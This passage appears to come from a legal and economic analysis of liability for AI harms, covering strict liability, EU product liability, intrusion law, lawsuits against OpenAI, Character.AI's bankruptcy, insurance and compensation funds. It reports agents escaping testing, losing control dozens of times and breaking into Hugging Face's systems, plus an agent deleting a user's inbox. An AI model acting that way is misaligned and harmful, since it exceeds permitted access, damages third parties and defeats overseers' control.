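It can be hard to separate the injuries a defect caused from those that would have happened anyway. If the claimant shows that the defect made the harm worse but nobody can tell by how much, under the products Restatement the manufacturer is liable for all of it. Some courts have instead required the claimant to prove which injuries came from the defect. A person who broke a leg in an accident with two impacts may then lose because they cannot prove which impact broke it.

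Choi's approach has larger gaps when applied to AI systems in general. Fault-tolerant software first has to detect a fault, but a chatbot's bad legal advice can look exactly like good legal advice. Some harm, such as the publication of a private medical record, is complete in a second and leaves nothing for the software to limit. The theory also doesn't help the six patients whom the dose check would have missed. A developer liable only for poor mitigation would have too little reason to prevent failures, so crashworthiness seems better as an addition to the other rules than as a replacement.

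### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for the damage from flying debris, however careful they were. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* applies this rule to any activity that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that is not in common use. Many states still use an older list of six factors, which includes the activity's value to the community.

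Weil wants courts to hold frontier AI developers strictly liable for harm, as they do people who use explosives or keep tigers, because developers cannot yet make powerful systems reliably safe. The companies know more about their own models than regulators do, and making them pay for any harm would give them a reason to use that knowledge. A rule that required only current best practice would not give them that reason, since best practice may be inadequate.

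In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) also argues for strict liability, based on the Hugging Face intrusion. Advanced models create a risk to computer systems that nobody can remove completely, and strict liability would spare judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. Porcaro suggests that the provider hosting a model and its user could both be liable for the full loss, so the victim could collect from either. But a small clinic that used a hosted model carefully could then end up paying for a fault that only the provider could have prevented.

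A hypothetical research project shows how strict liability can change a company's decision. Reasonable care would cost $1 million and still leave $6 million in expected harm to outsiders. A company that takes this care would pay only the $1 million under negligence, but an expected $7 million under strict liability.

| Benefit to the company | Benefit to others | Company's gain under negligence | Company's gain under strict liability | Gain to society |
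|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0 | 4 million, goes ahead | −2 million, stops | −2 million |
| 9 million | 0 | 8 million, goes ahead | 2 million, goes ahead | 2 million |
| 5 million | 4 million | 4 million, goes ahead | −2 million, stops | 2 million |

In the top row, strict liability stops a project that does more harm than good, while negligence allows it. This illustrates Weil's point that courts do not ask whether a trip was worth taking.

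The bottom row is the objection that strict liability will hold back innovation. Weil replies that if the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue at about the same pace. The middle row supports this reply, but the reply holds only if the company and its customers receive most of the benefits. If a model helps scientists find a drug whose formula everyone can later copy, much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. Weil acknowledges a related problem, that companies will neglect safety research because competitors also benefit from the results, and suggests prizes and subsidies. A government could likewise pay for projects with large public benefits. That seems better than having accident victims subsidise them, although a government may be slow and may choose the wrong projects.

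Existing law is a more immediate obstacle. Section 20 covers only physical harm, which means injury to people or damage to land and tangible property, and most of the known AI intrusions have involved data. Porcaro concedes that a claim would not be a "slam-dunk", but thinks that courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects, such as stopping hospital equipment. State legislatures could also pass a law that covers damage to data. Legislation seems sounder to me than relying on judges to stretch the words "physical harm", and companies would know in advance what liability they face.

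Common use is also a problem for Weil's proposal. In its commentary on section 20, the Institute treats electricity supply as common because almost every building has a connection, even though only a few companies provide it. By that standard, chatbots are probably in common use too. A plaintiff could respond by defining the activity more narrowly. Only a few companies train frontier models, and very few run thousands of hacking agents with the usual safeguards switched off. A claim about that kind of testing would have a much better chance of succeeding than one about AI in general.

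In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner gave another reason to limit strict liability. A toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, probably through someone's carelessness, and Posner saw no need for strict liability where ordinary care would have prevented the accident. OpenAI could use this argument about the July intrusion, since stopping the tests would have prevented it, but the defence would be awkward because it amounts to admitting negligence.

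Under strict liability, the victim still has to prove that the AI system caused the harm, which is hard if a criminal used one of several models or if an open-weight model passed between many people. Weil accepts that strict liability can't deal with harms such as election interference, where no particular person could sue, and that strict rules in one country may lead developers to move to another. A company can also avoid liability if the harm is larger than it can pay for.

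### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software, including AI systems and software that runs on the provider's computers, is a product. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

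A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts assessing this have to consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. If the defect is in a model that another company has built into its product, the victim can claim compensation from both that company and the model's developer.

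With AI, the evidence is usually in the developer's hands. A victim who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The directive also shifts part of the burden of proof:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant doesn't hand over relevant evidence as ordered | The product is defective |
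| The product breaks binding safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product is defective |
| The product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use | The product is defective |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because the product is technically complex, and the victim shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

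The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. The one for complex products will probably matter most in AI cases. In countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, it is much easier to show only that a defect is likely. If a diagnostic system misses an obvious tumour and experts can't trace the error through its parameters, the patient may still win by showing that the system probably performed worse than people are entitled to expect, unless the developer proves otherwise.

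The directive keeps the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, although member states can remove it. To use this defence, a manufacturer must now show that the defect could not have been discovered at any time while the product was under its control. A provider that keeps updating a hosted model therefore can't rely only on the state of scientific knowledge on the day of release. It is also liable if it fails to supply a safety update that the product needs.

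Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. It would not have helped Hugging Face, which is a company, and most of the agents in that intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI never placed on the market.

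In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have covered more of these cases, through claims based on fault. If a provider had broken a relevant duty, such as one in the AI Act, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. Victims could also have asked for evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal, which it did later that year. If an agent damages a company's systems, or software unfairly rejects a job applicant, the victim therefore still depends on national law and its rules on evidence.

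### Computer-intrusion law and autonomous agents

An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. The main US federal law against such intrusions is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prosecutors can enforce and some victims can use to sue for damages. As of August 2026, no court had decided how to judge intent under the Act when an AI system carries out the intrusion, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

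Those three lawyers think a company could be liable if it switches off safeguards and tests a capable hacking model with some connection to outside networks. They rely on a provision covering anyone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without permission and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. The weakness in their argument is that recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, and OpenAI intended to keep its agents inside the test.

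The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a student, had released a program that copied itself between computers and disabled many of them. He intended the program to enter other people's computers but not to damage them, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a judge let a claim continue over a remote software update that Porsche sent deliberately but that caused unintended damage to a car. A prosecutor would therefore need to argue that knowingly letting agents run after they have got onto the internet is close enough to intent. The warnings that OpenAI received before July would matter a good deal to that argument.

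The Act also rules out claims for the negligent design of software. Victims who sue for damages would therefore have to argue that OpenAI committed the intrusion, rather than that its software was defective.

An executive order of June 2026 tells federal prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it. A good record may show that the company was not reckless, but it may also show that the company knew what could happen, so it protects only a company that acted on its own assessment.

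In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still sees essential gaps in liability for the actions of AI agents, especially regarding model developers.

### The LASST suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), CNBC reported that no earlier public case appeared to have tried to make an AI developer answer for damage done by its own rogue AI. Hugging Face has not joined the suit. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because the obvious plaintiff was doing nothing.

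LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, which makes it illegal to access a computer, or cause someone to access it, "knowingly and without permission". It also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It doesn't ask for damages.

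OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". It cannot defend itself by arguing that the agents acted on their own, because a California law in force since 1 January 2026 bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. The law still allows other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability.

LASST will probably have more trouble with the word "knowingly". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control. Staff did see agents using the internet without permission in late May. But OpenAI says it did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, after the intrusion had ended. The case may depend on whether general knowledge that agents were getting out is enough, or whether OpenAI had to know they were entering someone else's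 computers.

LASST also has to show that it was harmed itself, since it is suing under the Unfair Competition Law. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the intrusion. California's courts accept some such losses, but OpenAI can reply that a group like LASST exists to give briefings about AI incidents. LASST's lawyers also represent the four nonprofits, led by Irreplaceable Education Fund, that are suing five AI companies, so a ruling on this point could affect both cases.

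Even if LASST wins, the order it wants may not change much. OpenAI is already forbidden to hack other companies, and it didn't tell its agents to do so. The order would let the court punish another intrusion as contempt, but the requested wording also includes "knowingly", so the same dispute would come up again. An order to monitor every test and stop it after an unexplained alert would be easier to enforce and would address what went wrong.

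### California's suit

California doesn't have to show any loss of its own. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on 16 November 2026, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. Bonta alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and withheld details when the state investigated.

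OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, and said the company had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to keep working with the office on safety standards for the whole industry.

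The reply that other laboratories have the same problem is a weak defence to negligence, because a whole industry can be careless. It could even help those who want strict liability. If every major laboratory has the problem despite its efforts, that suggests reasonable care does not remove the risk. The reply is stronger against an order that binds only OpenAI, since competitors could go on running similar tests.

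California makes one of its two main claims under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing among other things that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its safety framework. This claim is much easier to prove than a defect in the model, because a court can compare what a company promised with what it did without deciding how safe a model should be. However, liability for broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less.

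Many of the other suits against OpenAI take the same approach. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued the company on 14 October, mainly over claims that its products were safe. Iowa, one of the eight, added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. In the August letter about preserving records, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues had already told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, and had asked it to stop testing advanced hacking until it could do so in a controlled way. Florida went further in September and asked a court to block the development of new models without independent oversight.

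California's other claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people. The traditional examples are blocked roads and foul-smelling factories. A court can order the defendant to remove a nuisance before it injures anyone else.

Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply the doctrine to opioid painkillers, partly to avoid turning nuisance law into a general way of regulating products. OpenAI can make a similar argument, and can add that it has fixed what went wrong, whereas lead paint stays on the wall until someone removes it. California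 will presumably answer that more than 80 losses of control show a lasting problem, and its case would be much stronger if some of them occurred after the new safeguards were in place.

### Whether the penalties would deter anyone

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, plus OpenAI's profits from the conduct. These profits will be hard to calculate, since OpenAI never sold the research model involved. The size of the penalties depends almost entirely on what the court counts as one violation.

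| What counts as one violation | Number | Total for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each recorded action in the Hugging Face intrusion | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each Californian who read a misleading safety statement (invented number) | 1 million | $5 billion |

There is precedent for penalizing each statement separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. California may therefore get far more from proving that OpenAI misled people than from proving that it endangered them.

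To deter a company, the penalty has to outweigh what the company saves by being careless. Let S be the saving, d the increase in the chance of an incident, and q the chance that the state then proves a violation. The penalty F has to satisfy

d × q × F > S

Suppose a company saves $2 million by leaving its tests unmonitored, this raises the chance of an intrusion by 10 percentage points, and the state would prove half of such cases. Monitoring is then cheaper for the company only if the fine exceeds $2 million ÷ (0.1 × 0.5), or $40 million. A $400,000 fine would have an expected cost of only $20,000, while an $88 million fine would have an expected cost of $4.4 million. Bad publicity and lost customers add to the expected cost whatever the fine, so the necessary fine may be smaller.

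Like reporting duties, a large penalty can discourage honesty. OpenAI itself supplied the figure of 80, so the court would do better to impose most of the penalty for misleading statements and withheld information. Hugging Face would receive none of the money and would have to bring its own claim to recover the cost of the clean-up.

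## Harm larger than a company can pay for: insurance, funds and public guarantees

Fines and damages make a company careful only if it can pay them. A defendant is *judgment-proof* if its assets and insurance can't cover the damages a court would award. This leaves victims without full compensation. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that it also gives a company less reason to prevent the accident, because the company can't lose more than it owns.

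Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets and no insurance runs a system that has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The firm could halve that risk with a $50 million precaution.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| Firm's expected payment under strict liability | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

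The precaution's benefit to society is five times its cost, but taking it would leave the firm $45 million worse off, so the firm declines. A negligence rule gives the firm a slightly stronger incentive, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing and so saves the whole $10 million, but that is still far less than the $50 million the precaution costs. Under strict liability, the precaution pays for itself only if the firm has more than $10 billion to lose.

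The firm has even less reason to limit the damage. Suppose an automatic stop would reduce the harm from $50 billion to $25 billion without making the accident any less likely. Society would again save $250 million, but the firm would gain nothing because it would still lose its entire $1 billion in an accident. Liability gives a judgment-proof company only a weak reason to prevent accidents, and no reason to reduce their harm unless the reduction brings the loss below what the company owns.

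### What Anthropic tells its investors

The largest AI developers have far more than $1 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the registration statement that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public, reports that the company has about $131 billion on hand. That would cover the $50 billion in the example. But Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and if it failed, its suppliers might claim some of the money that victims would need. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. Anthropic's cash would cover less than 1% of a loss that large.

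Anthropic warns that all insurers together might not have enough money or specialist knowledge to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). The company's present policies also "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance has already proved insufficient once, when it did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

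Anthropic also expects that customers and users may sue over what its agents do. These agents have deep access to customers' systems and can work for days at a time, so they could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. The company's contracts limit its liability, but Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that it warns these limits may not be "enforceable or adequate". The company does not know whether courts will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else, or when an agent can legally bind the person who deployed it. The contract limits also don't protect the company against claims from people outside the contract, such as someone whose servers an agent has broken into.

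A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to list every risk its lawyers can think of, since investors may sue over any it leaves out. Anthropic's warnings about agents therefore don't show that it expects large claims. Its statement about insurance is more informative, because the company knows what its policies cover.

### What claimants can recover from Character.AI

Character Technologies, a much smaller AI company that runs the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. It now reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

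Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports from the court filings that Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs as well as "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, and by August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. An injured person may need years to win a case, and by then a company like this may have spent the money that would have paid the damages.

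Earlier in 2026, Character Technologies had agreed to settle five lawsuits by families, including one by Megan Garcia, the mother whose product liability claims a Florida judge had allowed to continue. Google, which Garcia had also sued, joined the settlement. A second defendant with plenty of money can matter more to a victim than any rule about fault. If Character Technologies still owed the families money on 12 October, they are now among its creditors.

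The company is selling nearly everything it has. Smirks and Pangs, a company formed in November, won the auction for the platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid at more than $32 million, but only $24.7 million of this is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology. If Disney's payment is all cash, the two sales will raise about $45 million in cash. The court must still approve them and has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

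The chief executive, Colin Adams, called the sale a successful outcome for "all of our stakeholders". The outcome for people with injury claims depends on how much money is left after creditors with higher priority are paid. Under American bankruptcy law, lenders who hold collateral are paid first, up to its value, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and certain priority debts, such as some wages and taxes. People with injury claims usually come next, alongside ordinary suppliers, and each receives the same percentage of what they are owed.

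In an invented case, a failed AI company raises $45 million. Lenders with collateral take $10 million, and the bankruptcy and priority debts cost another $10 million. The remaining $25 million has to cover $50 million owed to suppliers and $200 million in injury claims. Everyone receives

25 ÷ (50 + 200) = 10%

of what they are owed, so a family with a $10 million claim gets $1 million.

Nobody can yet do this calculation for Character.AI. The filings Bot Mutiny read in October did not cover how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits, and the company had not yet submitted its detailed lists of assets and debts. Claimants may recover more if the company had liability insurance that covers their cases. They may have trouble suing the new owner over past harm, because buyers in bankruptcy sales usually ask the court to free the assets from earlier claims.

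### Compulsory insurance

Many countries require drivers to carry liability insurance, partly because few drivers could pay for a serious injury themselves. A government could require the same of AI developers. If the firm in the first example had to insure the full $50 billion, a premium equal to the expected claims would be $500 million a year. The precaution would reduce the premium to $250 million, so the firm would save money by spending $50 million on it.

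The precaution becomes worthwhile for the firm once its assets and insurance together exceed $10 billion, so full cover isn't necessary. To make the automatic stop worthwhile too, they would have to exceed $25 billion, which is the harm that remains when the stop works.

Gabriel Weil proposes a requirement of this kind in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The required cover would rise with a model's dangerous abilities, which developers would estimate before training and measure before release. A company could go ahead only if it found an insurer that would sell it an affordable policy. This would help if managers underrate the danger, because they would have to convince an insurer that stands to lose money if they are wrong.

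An insurer can charge careful companies less only if it can tell them from careless ones. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, solved this by sending engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. According to research described in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), insurers have a similar interest in how nuclear companies manage safety. But the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to make their customers safer. An insurer that has sold $500 million of cover also has no financial reason to care whether the harm is $1 billion or $50 billion.

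Insurers set most prices from past losses, and for catastrophic AI accidents they have almost none. If ten developers had each operated for ten years without a catastrophe, and each year were an independent trial, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence limit on each developer's risk at about 3% a year. For a loss of $50 billion, a fair annual premium for one developer could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to $1.5 billion.

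Small losses are difficult to price too. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because it had left few records and might not do the same thing again in the same situation. To price such a loss, an insurer needs to know what happened and how often to expect it.

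The greater difficulty is that many customers may suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that all use AI agents, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the agents fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If the agents all use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer will receive no claims in most years and 10,000 in a bad one.

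| | Average cost per year | Cost in the worst year out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents fail independently | $10 million | about $21 million |
| One fault affects every agent | $10 million | $10 billion |

In the second case the insurer has to keep $10 billion available. If its investors want an extra 5% a year for leaving that money at risk, this costs $500 million a year, fifty times the expected claims. Each business would have to pay about $51,000 a year to insure against an expected loss of $1,000, so most would go without insurance.

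Insurers have behaved much as this calculation suggests. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drawn up an exclusion for almost any use of AI. Companies that have never bought a separate AI policy may therefore lose cover they assumed they had.

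At the same time, major insurers are trying out policies for chatbots that make things up, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026). One policy, developed by the company Armilla and sold through Lloyd's of London since 2025, can pay out if a chatbot's accuracy falls well below its tested level. Such policies cover frequent, limited and measurable failures. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only 0.6% of the loss in the first example.

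### Paying for a catastrophe in advance

Weil's main proposal is that when a developer causes a smaller harm that it can pay for, courts should also charge it for the risk of a catastrophe. The proposal therefore doesn't rely on anyone being able to pay after a catastrophe. Courts would use *punitive damages*, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. One purpose of these damages is to make up for harm that a wrongdoer would otherwise never have to pay for.

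The simplest version of the calculation is

extra damages per case = expected harm that nobody could pay for ÷ expected number of cases that victims can win

Suppose a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $100 million. It also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind that does $10 million of harm. If the smaller accident happens, the court orders the developer to pay $10 million in compensation and $100 million ÷ 0.2, or $500 million, in punitive damages. The developer's expected payment is therefore 20% of $510 million, or $102 million. This equals the total expected harm, so the developer has the right incentive even though it could never pay $1 trillion.

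A developer could exploit this by preventing smaller accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. If it halved the chance of the smaller accident, its expected payment would fall to $51 million, but the expected harm would fall only to $101 million. Weil acknowledges this problem, and the proposal would let courts award the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. The formula would give a lot of weight to how closely the two are connected.

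American law presents two obstacles. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, not for ordinary negligence, let alone strict liability. There is also no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. Weil believes courts could change both rules, but not for AI alone, and considers legislation more likely. Legislators could also announce the new rule before the first accident, whereas courts have to wait for a case, which may be too slow if AI advances quickly.

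A statute may not be enough, because the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the ratio in the example is 50 to 1. A legislature might do better to call the payment a civil penalty and have it paid to the state, which would also avoid giving one victim a $500 million windfall.

The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages should drop from $500 million to $5 million. Two juries that heard different experts could easily disagree by that much. Weil has urged technical researchers to help courts with such estimates, but the evidence needed to settle these estimates is the same evidence developers lack when they write a safety case.

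A more basic objection is that some catastrophes may come without smaller accidents beforehand. Weil accepts this and writes that liability would then probably not deter developers enough. The proposal works better for dangers like computer intrusions, which have already happened on a small scale, than for an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control. For companies that expect few smaller accidents, Weil relies more on the insurance requirement.

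### What nuclear power does

The United States dealt with a similar problem in 1957, when private companies hesitated to build nuclear power stations because one accident could bankrupt them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay and specifies where the money comes from. After a serious accident, operators give up the defence that they took reasonable care, so victims do not need to prove negligence.

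| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million per site |
| Payments after the accident | The operators of all large reactors | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion for about 95 reactors |
| Losses above the limit | Nobody automatically; Congress has promised to consider what further compensation is needed | No fixed amount |

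The first two layers come to a little over $16 billion. Operators owe at most about $25 million per reactor each year, so less than $3 billion is available in the first year unless someone advances the rest. In 2024 Congress extended the arrangement until the end of 2065.

The second layer solves part of the insurers' problem because nobody has to keep $16 billion idle. The industry collects the money only if an accident occurs. This arrangement also gives each operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an institute that inspects its members' reactors. An AI developer that might have to pay for harm caused by a competitor's escaped agents would have a good reason to share warnings.

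Critics call the limit a subsidy because the industry does not pay for the risk of harm above it. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the plant's operator paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, several times the American limit. Estimates of the subsidy vary enormously because they depend on the probability and cost of accidents that have almost never happened. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year per reactor, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000.

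Defenders of the limit can reply that without it, operators would go bankrupt before paying for the worst accidents in full, so victims lose only the difference between the limit and what the company could otherwise have paid. This defence is good for a small utility but weaker for a company with $131 billion, because a $16 billion limit would spare it most of what it could pay.

Kierans and colleagues suggest that AI developers could earn such a limit by having a federal body certify their safety practices. That might persuade companies to accept closer inspection. But the limit reduces what companies stand to lose and, as Kierans and colleagues point out, does not reduce the harm. If legislators offer one, it should at least be high enough to make the important precautions worthwhile for companies, which in the first example means above $10 billion.

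The pool would also be harder to organise for AI. Five frontier developers would each have to contribute $3 billion to raise $15 billion, and the accident might bankrupt one of them. Developers in other countries could stay out. A cyberattack by an unknown model is also much harder to trace to its source than a release of radiation from a reactor.

### Compensation funds and the state

An industry can also pay into a fund before anyone is hurt. Since 1988, the American vaccine injury programme has compensated people without asking whether the manufacturer was at fault. It is funded by a tax of 75 cents on most doses, and more on vaccines against several diseases. A similar fund for AI could help victims who can't tell which model harmed them, but somebody would still have to decide which losses AI caused. Vaccine officials can use a list of known injuries and the time within which each appears,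 but no such list exists for harm from general-purpose AI.

A fund can take decades to collect enough to cover a catastrophe. Suppose AI companies with combined revenue of $200 billion a year pay 1% of it into a fund. After five years, the fund has $10 billion. If an accident then causes $50 billion of harm, the government could lend the fund the other $40 billion, and the same levy would repay it in 20 years, before interest. After the Fukushima accident, Japan similarly set up a public body to finance compensation, and other nuclear companies contribute to it although they had no part in the accident.

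A levy of 1% on every company does not reward safety, because a company that doubles its risk pays no more and its careful competitors share the cost. A levy based on risk would be fairer, but whoever set it would need information that insurers lack. They might still be able to use rough categories, such as whether a company tests hacking agents without continuous monitoring. An open-weight developer may have little revenue to charge, so a fund that relies on revenue would miss some of the risk.

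Tran describes the state's role in other industries as *reinsurer of last resort*, paying for losses that insurers and funds cannot cover. The United States took on this role for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, when many insurers stopped covering it. Insurers pay their losses up to a threshold, the government pays 80% of the rest, and total losses above $100 billion a year are not covered. The government can recover some of its costs through charges on later policies.

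The main objection to government support is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. This objection is stronger for AI than for terrorism, because a business that buys terrorism insurance has little influence on whether terrorists attack, while a developer decides how to train, test and release its model. Tran also notes that governments support vaccination because it benefits the public, and questions whether private AI development deserves the same help.

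A guarantee makes a company more careless if it protects the company rather than only the victims. The firm in the first example expected to lose $1 billion in an accident that cost $50 billion. If the state pays victims the other $49 billion only after the firm has lost everything, the firm still stands to lose $1 billion. If the state rescues the firm to avoid a wider economic crisis, the firm expects to lose less and becomes more reckless. A government can reduce this moral hazard by promising in advance to pay victims only after the company's owners have lost their investment, but it may not keep that promise if hospitals and banks rely on the company's models.

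Some moral hazard would remain even then. Customers and neighbours who know the state will compensate them have less reason to object to a dangerous project, and legislators may feel less pressure to regulate it. But a government that knows it will pay also has a reason to demand inspections. It could make them a condition of the guarantee and sue any company that concealed a danger.

A national guarantee also covers only harm inside the country. If an American model shuts down a hospital in Kenya, the patients may have no claim on an American fund, and Kenya may not have an insurance market that could help them. Tran looks to international schemes for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries as examples, but expects rivalry between governments to make a similar agreement on AI difficult. Countries that compete to attract AI companies have a reason to keep levies low, and countries without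 a large developer have little to tax.

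## When mitigation and liability become the main protection

Insurance, funds and state guarantees determine who pays after an accident, but not how far a society should rely on paying afterwards instead of preventing the accident. A shop may choose to let its chatbot make occasional mistakes about delivery dates because refunds cost less than checking every answer. Hospitals have no such choice once a developer has published a model that can find flaws in their software. Nobody can take back the copies, so the hospitals have to protect themselves as well as they can. Mitigation is worthwhile for them if it works better than doing nothing, whereas for the shop it also has to work better than prevention.

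### Suing afterwards or setting rules beforehand

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares two ways of controlling dangerous activities, lawsuits by victims after an accident and safety rules set beforehand by a public authority. Shavell argues that the choice depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer may escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

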